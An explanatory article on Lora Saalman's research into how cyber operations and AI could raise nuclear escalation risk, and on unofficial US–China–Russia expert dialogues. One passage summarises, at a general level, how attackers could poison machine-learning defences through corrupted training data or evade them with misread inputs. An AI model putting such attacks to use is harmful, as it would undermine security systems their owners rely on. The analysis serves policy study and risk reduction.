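# Lora Saalman on cyber threats to nuclear stability and unofficial dialogue among the United States, China and Russia

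## How cyber operations can raise nuclear risk, and Saalman's work up to 2017

Lora Saalman is an American specialist on China who studies how cyber operations against nuclear forces and critical infrastructure could turn a dispute between states into a larger war. She has worked at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the EastWest Institute (EWI), a non-governmental organisation that arranged unofficial talks between rival powers. She has run workshops where Chinese, Russian, US and European experts discuss these dangers without negotiating for their governments.

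Saalman took her doctorate at Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to the Carnegie Endowment's staff profile, *Lora Saalman*, she was the first American to earn a doctorate from Tsinghua's Department of International Relations. She wrote her dissertation in Chinese, on export controls and the modernisation of the Chinese and Indian militaries. She later trained at the SANS Institute, a US company that teaches computer security, in hacking tools, incident handling and the protection of industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as turbines and pumps. The evidence for this training is a single line in EWI's profile, *Lora Saalman*.

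Chinese officers and scholars write about cyber conflict largely in Chinese-language journals. Much of the argument over nuclear danger depends on whether an intruder could get into a guarded network and change what it does.

### Warning, command and communication

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which leaders receive warning of attack and order or withhold nuclear use. It includes early-warning satellites and radars, the command centres that assemble their data, and the links that carry orders to missile crews, submarines and aircraft. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay (2019) writes that the weapons must always be ready when a legitimate order comes and must never go off without one. These requirements conflict. Missiles kept ready for immediate launch are easier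 to launch by mistake. Locks and separate storage prevent mistakes, but they give an enemy more time to destroy the weapons or cut them off.

Early-warning systems have used computers since the 1950s (Wan, Kastelic and Krabill 2021, *The Cyber–Nuclear Nexus*), and these computers also give intruders a way in. Klare (2019), in *Cyber Battles, Nuclear Outcomes*, points out that NC3 combines devices and software of many ages and origins, that someone could tamper with components during manufacture or delivery, and that the whole system depends on a much less protected electrical grid. The publicly known precedents are operations against related targets. The Stuxnet malware, which the United States and Israel built, sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme, and the United States reportedly interfered with North Korean missile tests.

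Most of the ways such an operation can raise nuclear risk depend on what leaders believe. In the plainest case, an intruder who alters warning data could make an attack appear where there is none, or hide a real one. Klare adds that malware can do harm even if it never runs, because leaders who learn that it is in their warning systems may stop trusting those systems and interpret an ambiguous signal as the start of an attack.

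A government that is losing contact with its forces may conclude that it must use them soon or not at all. It may also put them on higher alert or give field commanders advance authority to launch. Jacquelyn Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, an article for a Texas National Security Review roundtable, warns that both precautions make an accidental launch more likely.

A victim can also mistake espionage for preparation to attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis described how one state's defensive steps can frighten another, and Ben Buchanan extended the idea to computer networks in his 2016 book, *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. Lindsay applies it to NC3. Spies and saboteurs break in by the same methods, and reconnaissance can lead to sabotage, as it did with Stuxnet. A defender who finds an intruder's code therefore cannot tell whether a spy or a saboteur put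 it there.

Entanglement, the use of the same satellites, networks or bases for conventional and nuclear missions, makes the mistake easier. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment argued in 2018 that in a war between the United States and either China or Russia, each side would have good conventional military reasons to attack the other's communications, and could unintentionally weaken its nuclear command by doing so.

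Lindsay considers another route the most dangerous, in which one state secretly disables its rival's NC3. The attacker cannot use this as a threat, because the rival would then repair the damage. The rival stands firm because it still believes its deterrent works, and the attacker stands firm because it knows otherwise. Both reason correctly from what they know, yet this leaves no room for a settlement.

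The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review named cyberattacks as one form of non-nuclear attack that could bring a nuclear response, and Klare reports that critics saw this as a dangerous widening of policy. Wan and colleagues find that nuclear-armed states generally leave it unclear, sometimes on purpose, which cyber operations would bring such a response. The ambiguity is worst for critical infrastructure, because each country draws up its own list of the systems, such as power, health and communications, whose failure would seriously harm its society.

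### A hypothetical case

In a hypothetical case, two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are in a standoff over an island. B has a satellite ground station that both receives data from its early-warning satellites and relays orders to its warships. Such a station is a realistic target. Schneider notes that links to fixed satellite stations are easier to attack electronically than radio relays that move with a ship or an aircraft.

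Some months earlier, A's intelligence service put code on the station's network to follow the ships, giving little thought to the station's nuclear role. When the standoff begins, B's technicians search their networks and find the code. They can see that it copies traffic and can accept new instructions from outside, but they can't tell what those instructions would be.

B's commanders can disconnect the station while they clean it and lose part of their warning coverage in the week they most need it, or they can keep it running without knowing whether its data are accurate. They choose to disconnect it. With little evidence to go on, B's leaders suspect that A wanted this, and they move their mobile missiles out of garrison to protect them from a first strike.

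A's satellites photograph the missiles leaving. A's leaders do not know that B has found the code, so they look for another explanation, and an obvious one is that B is preparing to attack. Even if they guessed the truth, they could reassure B only by admitting to the operation, and B could not check their account of its purpose. If one of B's radars now detects an object it cannot identify, the officers on duty must judge it with one fewer sensor, believing that A has been inside the system.

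The escalation can stop at any step. B may have a second ground station, or other radars that show no incoming attack. Its leaders may also decide to wait because they don't know what is happening. Lindsay makes this last point, arguing that anyone who offers a simple account of escalation must explain why leaders who have lost confidence in their NC3 would attack when they could back down.

### The dispute over feasibility

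Lindsay lists twenty-one ways cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation and doubts that many attackers could bring them about. An operation against NC3 would need long reconnaissance, expert knowledge of the particular weapons, rehearsal, and a good guess at how the enemy's staff would cope when their equipment failed. Stuxnet took years to prepare, even though its target was an enrichment plant rather than a working arsenal. An attacker would also want forces in reserve in case the victim discovered the intrusion, so the likely attackers are other nuclear powers. Lindsay considers four of the twenty-one routes plausible and thinks nuclear war by any of them very unlikely, but worries that they slightly increase the chance of it. Lindsay sees the greatest risk when a country with a small arsenal and weak cyber defences faces a strong nuclear power with skilled hackers, as with North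 Korea and the United States, and a moderate risk among the United States, Russia and China, the powers at the centre of Saalman's later workshops.

Other scholars doubt that cyber operations destabilise crises at all. Schneider divides the field into two camps. Writers who start from theories of nuclear stability mostly expect instability. Those who start from the record of cyber conflict have examined large sets of incidents, conventional wars, war games and survey experiments, and they find that cyber operations are not associated with more violent crises. Lindsay's work falls into both camps, with the NC3 report in the first and an earlier study of Stuxnet in the second.

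The second camp's evidence mostly concerns cyber operations in general, so applying it to nuclear forces is an inference. The evidence that does concern nuclear cases is mixed. According to Schneider, people have so far reacted very cautiously to nuclear false alarms, but war games suggest that a cyber exploit that threatens the other side's ability to retaliate can make the side holding it dangerously overconfident.

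Schneider argues that both camps have neglected the shape of the networks. If a few large hubs carry everything and serve only nuclear forces, an attacker can be fairly sure what a strike on them would achieve, which makes a deliberate first strike more tempting. If conventional forces share those hubs, inadvertent escalation is the more likely outcome, because an attack meant for the conventional war also affects nuclear forces. Many small nodes with many paths between them are hard to disable, but sharing them between conventional and nuclear forces adds complexity and raises the chance of an accident. A network of small nodes that serves only nuclear forces resists attack best, but it is also the least efficient and most expensive.

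Modern warning networks have so many sensors that disabling one achieves little. But their data go to a few processing centres, where software, increasingly using machine learning, sorts them. Schneider expects that an attacker would struggle to shut down such a centre for long. Feeding it false data is more likely to work and more dangerous, because operators who catch a few errors may stop believing anything the system shows them. These are hypotheses based on network theory and unclassified descriptions of nuclear forces, and outsiders cannot test them on the real networks.

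Lindsay and Schneider agree that a disabling attack is very hard, but they disagree about what to fear most. Lindsay is most worried about a cyber operation that succeeds undetected, and Schneider about a loss of trust in data. The difference matters for dialogue because talking may make rivals less likely to misread an intrusion, but it does little about an attacker who benefits from secrecy.

### What unofficial talks can do

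Track 1 is official negotiation between governments. Track 2 is dialogue among experts who have no official role in it, and Track 1.5 mixes such experts with officials who attend in a private capacity. Practitioners disagree about the exact boundary, as Santoro and Gromoll (2020) acknowledge in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*. Their paper is about a Track 1.5 series on nuclear weapons that US and Chinese institutions held from 2004 to 2019, usually twice a year. Saalman did not run the series, but it is a good guide to what such meetings achieve.

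The unofficial dialogue let Americans discuss nuclear strategy with Chinese counterparts even though Beijing would not open sustained government talks on it. In the first years the Chinese delegates read out prepared positions. After three to five years of meeting the same people, they began to say which questions Beijing was still debating, and sometimes contradicted one another in front of the Americans. Officers from China's missile force at first stayed away, then sat silently along the wall, and eventually gave papers. The two sides also found that they had been using the same words differently. "Deterrence", for example, suggested blackmail to the Chinese, and it took four or five years to reach a common understanding of such terms. Participants spoke more freely in small groups and tabletop exercises, in which they played out a crisis on paper, than in plenary sessions.

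The series failed in its main aim of preparing official talks. Chinese participants eventually argued that a successful Track 1.5 dialogue made official (Track 1) talks unnecessary. Several of them favoured official talks, and one remarked that Beijing "was not listening to us". The US side suspended the series in 2019. Santoro and Gromoll still judge it worth the money, but they were involved in it. Both attended many of the rounds, and Santoro helped to organise them, with funding from the US Defense Department.

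Confidentiality lets participants speak this frankly, but it also limits how others can use what they say. The organisers of the US–China series asked that nobody quote a participant by name. Many meetings adopt the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what was said but may not reveal who said it. In 2018, for example, the computer scientist Peter Bernard Ladkin, writing in a volume that Saalman edited, reported a suggestion that the launch-site part of the US missile system is "fairly robust" against cyber threats from new technologies. His source was a 2017 workshop under the Chatham House Rule, so readers cannot tell whether the judgement came from a missile engineer or a diplomat.

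### Beijing, Honolulu and Stockholm, 2010 to 2017

Saalman joined the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute, in April 2010 and worked at the centre it shared with Tsinghua University in Beijing. There she organised seven seminar series with more than 50 events, by the Carnegie Endowment's count. They brought senior and younger experts together to discuss China and arms control, China and South Asia, and China and Russia. One event, in July 2013, was about the nuclear relationship between China and Russia, which few people had studied although the two countries were drawing closer. She also edited *The China-India Nuclear Crossroads*, a book that came out of one of the first conferences on nuclear relations between China and India. In this period she worked on nuclear and regional subjects, and cyber operations were not yet her main theme.

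That changed when she taught at the Daniel K. Inouye Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, a US Defense Department institute in Honolulu, from 2013 to 2016. Her teaching there covered cybersecurity, and she took the SANS courses during the same period. She also wrote tabletop exercises on managing a cyber crisis, cyber terrorism, intrusions at nuclear facilities and cross-domain deterrence, which means threatening to answer an attack in one field, such as cyberspace, with action in another. The source is again EWI's profile of her, which doesn't give the exercises' scenarios, participants or results.

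In 2016 she moved to Stockholm to direct SIPRI's programme on China and global security, and kept up her contacts in China. That year she moderated a Chinese-language panel on cybersecurity and arms control at Tsinghua. In November she spoke on deterrence in cyberspace at a seminar in Suzhou. The co-sponsors listed by SIPRI included China's Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. SIPRI's notice gives the topic and venue of her talk but does not describe her argument.

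On 17 and 18 January 2017, Saalman led a workshop at SIPRI on the growing closeness of Russia and China. It drew more than 70 participants, with 30 presenters from 15 countries in Europe and Asia, according to SIPRI's *Workshop on Russia and China and their impact on Asia and Europe*. One panel covered both cyberspace and terrorism. Participants debated whether openness about arsenals reassures rivals or unsettles them, and whether red lines make miscalculation more likely. Two months later SIPRI published the essays, edited by Saalman, as *China–Russia Relations and Regional Dynamics* (2017).

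Her own essay forms half of a chapter, *New Domains of Crossover and Concern in Cyberspace*, and draws on 434 Chinese-language documents about the crisis in Ukraine, written by academics, engineers, officials and soldiers. More than a quarter dealt with outside propaganda and elections in Ukraine. Some writers, including an expert from the force that then ran China's missiles, blamed Ukraine's instability on US and European cyberattacks. They argued that China therefore needed tighter control of information at home and stronger means of counterattack. Saalman concluded that Chinese thinking was moving towards the broad Russian idea of conflict in cyberspace, which includes public opinion as well as machines.

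The documents are better evidence of what Chinese specialists were writing after 2014 than of what the Chinese state was doing. For the latter, Saalman turned to cases such as APT30, a decade-long espionage campaign against targets in 17 countries that investigators suspected came from China. She acknowledged that it is hard to prove who carried out such operations. She hardly discussed nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) in the essay. It bears on nuclear risk indirectly, because if Chinese and Russian experts count propaganda as an attack and Americans do not, the two sides will disagree about who started a crisis. In the other half of the chapter, Amirudin Bin Abdul Wahab, the head of Malaysia's national cybersecurity agency, complained that China, Russia and the United States were all reluctant to discuss their cyberwarfare programmes, and called for work on definitions as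 a first step.

### The volume on critical infrastructure

Saalman's last project from this period was *Integrating Cybersecurity and Critical Infrastructure*, a book that grew out of a SIPRI workshop on 18 December 2017. She moderated the workshop and edited the book, six other people wrote its signed chapters, and the Japanese government paid for the project. The book is dated March 2018, when she had already left her SIPRI post and was a vice president at EWI.

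Ladkin's chapter is the one on nuclear weapons. He distinguishes two ways a system can fail. A component may stop behaving as it should, which he calls a loss of functional integrity, or it may work perfectly but have false information about the world, a loss of information integrity. He then follows a US missile launch from the warning sensors to the silo. Crews at the launch site check an order by largely physical procedures, which are hard to hack. He worries more about the communications that carry the order, since someone might block or forge it. To fake an incoming attack, an intruder would have to falsify infrared data from satellites and data from radars in step, because the United States compares the two. Ladkin regards that as unrealistic. The equipment between the sensors and the president remains exposed, along with any newer data analysis that feeds the decision. Eight years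 later Schneider placed the greatest danger at much the same point, through quite different reasoning.

The other chapters in Saalman's volume cover civilian systems and describe gaps in responsibility. Keiko Kono of Japan's National Institute for Defence Studies shows that the Japanese military's cyber unit could defend only the military's own networks, while the civilian security centre could respond only to incidents at a short list of public bodies. Private companies owned about 90 per cent of the country's information technology. Sarah Backman finds that the European Union has made quick progress since 2013, but much less on defence, where member states are sensitive about EU involvement. Their reluctance to share sensitive information remains an obstacle in all fields.

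Gary Brown, formerly the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command, and Eneken Tikk, an Estonian specialist in cyber policy, disagree in separate chapters about international rules for cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts recommended a voluntary norm that states not damage one another's critical infrastructure. A successor group broke up in 2017 without agreeing that the laws of war apply in cyberspace. Brown thinks negotiating norms was a mistake, because norms grow out of what states do openly, and in cyberspace states hide what they do. He would begin with bilateral agreements between allies. Tikk is more hopeful and sees the UN experts' recommendations as a checklist that governments can still use.

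The volume's conclusions lean towards Brown's plan but warn that coalitions of like-minded states could split the world into blocs with separate rules. That objection is serious for the nuclear problem because the states most likely to misread one another's intrusions are rivals. The conclusions recommend bringing together experts from "like-minded and even dissenting states" to prepare for official talks. The twelve speakers at the December workshop came from Japan, Sweden, the United Kingdom, Estonia and the United States, with none from China or Russia.

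## The EastWest Institute years and the research on AI and nuclear risk, 2018 to 2021

Chinese and Russian experts did take part in Saalman's next large project, a SIPRI study of how AI might affect nuclear risk. By then she was EWI's vice president for the Asia-Pacific. By July 2019 she had become a senior fellow there, and EWI filed news of her work under its cyberspace programme. She stayed affiliated with SIPRI as an associate senior fellow, and SIPRI published the project's results. The latest dated record of her EWI post is EWI's notice *Dr. Saalman Co-hosts SIPRI Workshop on Nuclear Challenges in South Asia* (2020), about an online meeting that December with 13 speakers and more than 60 participants.

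Her publicly documented work in these years is mainly about AI and autonomy, the ability of a machine to carry out tasks without human input. It covers cyber operations as one way to corrupt the data and software that such machines depend on.

The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a US foundation, paid for the SIPRI project, which lasted two years and produced three regional volumes and a final report. The project's first workshop was in Stockholm on 22 and 23 May 2018. Saalman described participants' views on "black box" systems, whose users cannot trace how an output came about, in the EastWest Institute's *Dr. Lora Saalman Joins SIPRI Workshop on Impact of Technologies* (2018). Participants thought such unpredictability might be useful against an enemy, but that commanders want to know what their own weapons will do.

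Participants also discussed the legal reviews of new weapons required by Article 36 of a protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Some objected that these reviews miss decision-support systems, which sort information and suggest options to a commander. This gap is serious for nuclear forces because bad advice to a leader could do more harm than a badly guided missile. Participants also saw benefits, such as better surveillance of nuclear facilities and better measurement of how much fissile material a country produces.

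The East Asian workshop followed in Beijing on 6 and 7 September 2018, co-hosted by the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations. Experts from China, Japan, South Korea, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States worked in small groups on scenarios in which military AI could upset strategic stability, the condition where no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for more arms. Saalman edited the resulting book, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), wrote several of its chapters and translated the essays of two Chinese contributors.

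Many of the contributors expected AI to appeal to both weak and strong states. A state with a small arsenal and poor early warning could use it to detect an attack sooner and respond faster, and a stronger state could use similar techniques to find the weaker one's missiles. Li Xiang, an engineer at the China Shipbuilding Information Center, describes how the second use could threaten China's deterrent, which depends partly on enemies being unsure where its mobile missiles are. If American software worked out the missiles' routes and launch sites from reconnaissance data, the United States would have less reason to fear that some would survive a first strike.

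### Missed attacks and false alarms

A warning system can report an attack that is not happening (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative). According to Saalman, American analysts worry mostly about false positives. She reviewed 904 Chinese-language technical and strategic writings on AI and autonomy and concluded that Chinese analysts are much more afraid of false negatives.

They have in mind a fast, stealthy and precise American strike, perhaps with conventional weapons, that China's sensors would fail to detect. It might destroy much of China's modest nuclear force before Beijing knew a war had begun. One Chinese participant at the Beijing workshop said that China had not changed its no-first-use policy. The participant added that China would have to take countermeasures in advance if American advances turned its second strike into a "third strike", meaning that it might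 suffer successive attacks with no chance to retaliate.

AI appeals to planners with this fear because it can sort more sensor data than people can, and faster. Saalman allows that this could be stabilising, since China would feel less insecure if it could see an attack coming and be sure it could retaliate. But with any given sensor, an operator who wants to miss fewer attacks must accept fainter signals as evidence of one, so more harmless objects will set off the alarm. Better software can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms, but a government that fears only missed attacks may use the whole improvement to reduce those. If it also adopts launch on warning, firing its missiles when sensors report an attack and before any warhead lands, it has little time to discover a false alarm. Saalman concludes that the fear of false negatives could lead China to automate command and control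 in ways that produce a false positive.

Her evidence for the fear is stronger than her evidence for the automation. Many of the writings come from universities and engineering institutes, and she does not report in her chapter how many discuss missed attacks. She found little or no discussion of keeping a human in the loop, which means requiring a person to approve what a machine does. But the work she cites on this point is a conference paper about drone data links, and engineers may have left the question of who approves a launch to others.

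Some Chinese authors are more hopeful. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, describes a 2018 Tsinghua University report that argued better reconnaissance would give leaders who distrust each other more credible information. In 2022 a scholar at Dalian Maritime University expected AI to make early warning more reliable and misjudgement less likely. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* reports that Chinese researchers recognise the risk of false alarms and the need for safeguards, but notes that the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military text, strongly emphasises rapid response and hardly mentions false alarms.

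### Uncrewed and hypersonic vehicles

Uncrewed aircraft and submarines can stay out for long periods and are harder to destroy in a first strike than missiles at a known base. Saalman therefore expected states to favour them for carrying nuclear weapons. Russia had been fairly open about its plans, which included a nuclear warhead for Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle with intercontinental range. China left it unclear whether its new vehicles would carry nuclear weapons, conventional weapons or only sensors.

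Saalman's main concern about the Chinese vehicles was swarms, large groups of cheap drones coordinated by software. They could follow, and perhaps obstruct, American ships and submarines. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 had proposed low-yield nuclear missiles for submarines, so a drone shadowing a vessel on a conventional mission might collide with one that carried nuclear weapons. Neither government could be certain the collision was an accident. Saalman thinks China's ambiguity about what its vehicles carry might make the United States more cautious, but might also lead it to prepare for the worst.

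In another chapter, Saalman draws on more than 300 Chinese articles about hypersonic glide vehicles. A rocket carries such a vehicle to the edge of space, and it then glides towards its target at more than five times the speed of sound, changing course on the way. The forces on it shift quickly and are hard to model in advance. Chinese engineers were using neural networks, a form of machine learning, to keep the vehicle under control in flight despite these unknowns.

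Saalman suggests that this research may mark a shift towards a more offensive version of "active defence", China's long-standing military doctrine. Engineering papers are weak evidence for a change of doctrine, and she may have misread some of them. She cites papers on "global approximation" as evidence that the vehicles are not just for short or intermediate ranges. In neural-network research, that phrase normally refers to how well a network can reproduce a mathematical function over its whole domain, so the papers may have nothing to do with distance.

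### Tampering with data and software

AI gives intruders a new target and may also make them more capable. Liu Yangyue of China's National University of Defense Technology discusses both effects in a chapter of Saalman's volume on deterring cyberattacks. Defenders can use machine learning to monitor a network for known threats or abnormal behaviour, respond sooner and identify attackers more easily, which makes attacks harder and riskier. But an attacker can "poison" a machine-learning program by corrupting its training data, or can find inputs that it misinterprets, and so get past a defence that its owners trust.

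Machine learning might also automate finding software flaws and planning attacks. When someone sabotages a well-guarded facility, as with Stuxnet, investigators can assume that a state did it, because few others have the skill. If small groups gain that skill, investigators can no longer assume this. Liu concludes that the effect on deterrence is unclear, since AI could strengthen both attack and defence. Li Xiang thinks the outcome depends on who has the technology. Two rivals with similar strength in AI could deter each other in cyberspace, but a single dominant power would make cyberspace less stable.

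The danger for NC3 is clearest in early warning. Suppose software has learned from past satellite data to tell a missile launch from a fire on the ground. An intruder who altered that data could make the software miss a certain kind of launch or report one that never happened, and the officers on duty might see only its output. Participants in the Beijing workshop similarly feared that someone might infiltrate command systems because AI gathers information from so many scattered sources. They also thought that more sources could give leaders a fuller picture of a threat.

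*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, published by SIPRI in October 2025, makes the connection more explicit. It warns that corrupted training data could distort a system's advice, that a cyber operation could cause this deliberately, and that the system's opacity could allow the error to lead to a dangerous decision. There have also been very few nuclear crises to train a system on. In 2019 Saalman had contrasted American fears of false alarms with Chinese fears of missed attacks. The 2025 report treats both errors as risks for any state that relies more on AI in its nuclear forces.

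In another SIPRI paper, *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025) write that AI can add to nuclear risk even when it has no role in nuclear forces. A state might use AI in a sophisticated cyberattack on a space system that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, and the victim might respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. Entanglement already makes that mistake possible without AI, and they leave open whether AI changes the nature of the risk or only makes it worse.

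The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating* reports that some Chinese specialists also think AI-enabled cyberattacks could disrupt nuclear infrastructure and increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons in a crisis. Chinese specialists are still debating how vulnerable China would become if it used AI to process its early-warning data.

### The conclusions of 2020

The project's final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, is more cautious than some of the earlier chapters. Boulanin, Saalman and three colleagues (2020) had no doubt that AI would affect nuclear forces, from early warning to delivery, but expected states to adopt it slowly. They found little official information about what each state planned.

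They argued that AI's effect on stability would depend on which state gained from it. If a dominant power used AI to improve its nuclear forces, a weaker rival could lose confidence in its deterrent, whereas a weaker state that improved its own forces might restore the balance. AI could also do harm before anyone deployed it, because a government that expected a rival's AI programme to threaten its missiles eventually might take destabilising precautions at once, even if the programme had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

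The five authors found it hard to imagine AI alone causing nuclear use. Political tension, poor communication and unclear signals would matter at least as much. Jiang Tianjiao, a Chinese contributor to the 2019 volume, was even more sceptical, believing that people had probably exaggerated AI's strategic effects, as they had with cyber technology. This caution fits Lindsay's point that leaders who lose confidence in their NC3 can still back down.

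Boulanin and colleagues recommended that officials, companies and civil society learn more about the risks, and that nuclear-armed states share information to reduce misunderstanding. They also wanted states to work together on the problems AI raises, explore its use in arms control, and possibly agree on limits to AI in nuclear forces.

Saalman's own position is clearer in *The Impact of AI on Nuclear Deterrence: China, Russia, and the United States*, an April 2020 article for the East-West Center in Honolulu, a different organisation from EWI. Saalman (2020) argued that the United States was increasingly responding to China and Russia, although observers had traditionally thought of those two countries as responding to American weapons. In her account, Russia's Poseidon and short-range nuclear weapons, and China's ambiguity about what its new vehicles would carry, were driving American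 interest in low-yield missiles. On this view, talks between any two of the three countries leave out part of what drives the competition.

She thought it might be too early for an official agreement on AI and nuclear risk. Instead, she proposed reviving the lapsed Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues, adding AI to their agendas and using them to prepare for talks among all three countries. This was ambitious, since the US–China series that Santoro and Gromoll describe had failed to lead to official talks even between those two countries.

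### Talks in Beijing and EWI's study with Moscow

Saalman presented the research to Chinese experts in their own language. The EastWest Institute's *Dr. Saalman Talks AI and Nuclear Risk in Beijing* describes her July 2019 talks at Tsinghua University's World Peace Forum and at an annual meeting of scholars of politics and international relations. She discussed how machine learning and autonomy might stabilise or destabilise military relations between states.

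In October she returned for a seminar on international security and for the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference. The EastWest Institute's *Dr. Saalman Speaks at 9th Beijing Xiangshan Forum in Beijing* lists coverage of her remarks and interviews in several Chinese outlets, including the *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper. The institute's notices do not record how her audiences responded, so they are evidence of her access to Chinese experts and officers but not of any influence on them.

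In these years EWI also had a Track 2 project with Russia, in partnership with an institute for information security at Moscow State University. EWI's account of the project does not mention Saalman. The idea arose in late 2017, after the UN group of government experts had broken up. At a meeting in Germany in April 2018, the two institutes formed a working group with experts from the Cyber Policy Institute in Estonia and Finland, the ICT4Peace Foundation in Switzerland, and Korea University. Anatoly Streltsov coordinated the group with Eneken Tikk, who had written a chapter of Saalman's 2018 volume.

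The group chose three of the norms that the UN experts had recommended in 2015, expecting them to be the easiest. One asks states to protect their own critical infrastructure. Another asks them to respond when a state whose infrastructure is under attack requests help. The third asks them not to harm another state's emergency response teams, the specialists who handle computer incidents, and not to use such teams for attacks. By 2020 the members had concluded that they could not agree on a set of recommendations even for these. The EastWest Institute's *Agreeing to Disagree* reproduces a comment in which the Western experts name three points of dispute:

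- **Existing international law.** The Western experts thought states could apply rules such as the ban on intervention and the duty to settle disputes peacefully, if they discussed how to interpret them. The Russians doubted that existing law would be much use in cyberspace unless states developed it further.
- **The status of the norms.** In the Russian view, states will carry them out only once treaties or state practice make them legally binding. The Western experts thought governments could already act on them through existing law and national policy.
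- **Attribution.** The two sides disagreed about how much the problem of proving who carried out an attack matters to these norms. The Western experts saw it mainly as a dispute between strategic rivals. Most countries were still developing the ability to trace attacks, and better defences might make the question less important.

Only Western experts wrote the comment, so the Russian members might have described their own views differently. The failure is still discouraging for efforts to reduce nuclear risk. These norms protect civilian systems and emergency teams, and both sides had expected to agree on them easily. A promise to stay out of each other's NC3 would raise the same questions about law and proof, and governments are far more secretive about those networks.

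### Human control in US–China statements

China and the United States have made more progress on the narrower question of whether a human must decide to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that a human must make that decision when they met in Lima in November 2024. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls their understanding encouraging but nonbinding. It was a notable step for China because Saalman had found so little about human control in the technical writings she reviewed for the 2019 volume.

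China's later wording was less specific. In her 2026 study, Saalman notes that China's arms control white paper of November 2025 returned to a phrase the country had used at the United Nations in 2021, human control over "relevant weapon systems", which does not mention nuclear weapons. She also finds it unclear what China means by control. The United States speaks of "human control" over nuclear decisions but only of "human judgement" over conventional force, which leaves some doubt about which standard applies to missiles and aircraft that can carry either kind of weapon. SIPRI's October 2025 report describes similar uncertainty about what states in general mean by control. Some may mean that a person must approve each action, and others that a person supervises the machine and can step in.

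In November 2026 President Donald Trump and Xi appeared to go further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear use. After they met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", since it could describe an officer who only watches a machine's decisions on a screen.

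These understandings concern who makes the decision, but much of the danger in the SIPRI research comes from the information that person receives. The Arms Control Association raises this objection to the Lima understanding, warning that AI elsewhere in NC3 may give leaders false confidence in what they know. SIPRI's 2025 report adds that people can come to accept a machine's suggestions as their own judgement. A president with sole authority to launch could still order a strike because someone had tampered with the warning data.

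## Workshops with Chinese, Russian, US and European experts, 2022 and 2023

By 2022 Saalman was a senior researcher at SIPRI, working mainly on cyber operations. The German Federal Foreign Office was funding a 17-month SIPRI project on the cyber postures of China, Russia and the United States, meaning their declared strategies, institutions, laws and capabilities for defence and offence in cyberspace. SIPRI wanted to find out how the three postures were developing and affecting one another, and then to advise the European Union on escalation.

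Saalman wrote the project's publications with two SIPRI colleagues, Fei Su from China and Larisa Saveleva Dovgal from Russia. Saveleva Dovgal had previously worked at the PIR Center in Moscow, where her subjects included US nuclear policy. Together, the three could read official documents in Chinese, Russian and English.

### The two workshops

The first workshop took place in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2022, eight months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. SIPRI held it with the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) America, a research institute in the city. More than 30 technical, legal, diplomatic, academic and military experts came from China, Russia, the United States and Europe. According to ORF America's *Cyber Postures and Dynamics*, Saalman and Su led the meeting with Andreas Kuehn of ORF America. Six panels covered new trends in cyberspace, the postures of the four sides,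 and what relations among Beijing, Moscow and Washington meant for the EU.

The second workshop took place in Stockholm on 13 and 14 June 2023, while the war was still going on. It again drew more than 30 experts from China, Russia, the United States and Europe, some of whom joined online. This time the six panels covered actual intrusions and attacks. Participants discussed the political, financial, technical and military damage, how governments and companies had responded, and what might make such incidents less dangerous, according to SIPRI.

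Saalman's 2017 workshop on critical infrastructure had no speakers from China or Russia, so bringing in experts from both during a war was an achievement. The balance among the four sides is less clear. In the report that followed the Washington meeting, Saalman, Su and Saveleva Dovgal thank 30 institutions whose staff took part or gave interviews. Most are American, one is Chinese (Tsinghua University) and one is Russian (the PIR Center). This suggests that the participants were mainly American, although an institution may have sent several people and some Chinese or Russian experts may work for Western institutions.

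The list includes US Cyber Command but no Chinese or Russian government body. Germany's cyber ambassador, Regine Grienberger, whose ministry funded the workshops, gave a keynote address at both. Both workshops followed the Chatham House Rule. SIPRI's notices give the topics but not the participants' disagreements.

### Do China and Russia think alike?

In *Cyber Posture Trends in China, Russia, the United States*, Saalman, Su and Saveleva Dovgal (2022) reject the assumption that Chinese and Russian cyber strategies are aligned. Western observers often treat the two countries as a single camp in cyberspace. Both promote "cyber sovereignty", the idea that a state should control how people use networks on its territory, and they jointly proposed a code of conduct at the United Nations in 2011 and 2015. The paper's main evidence against alignment is the difference between two terms.

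"Cybersecurity" mostly means protecting computers and networks from intrusion, theft and damage. "Information security", as China and Russia use the term, also covers the content that networks carry, including news, opinion and propaganda. A foreign website that encourages Russians to protest would therefore threaten information security but not cybersecurity, while malware that shuts down a power station would threaten both.

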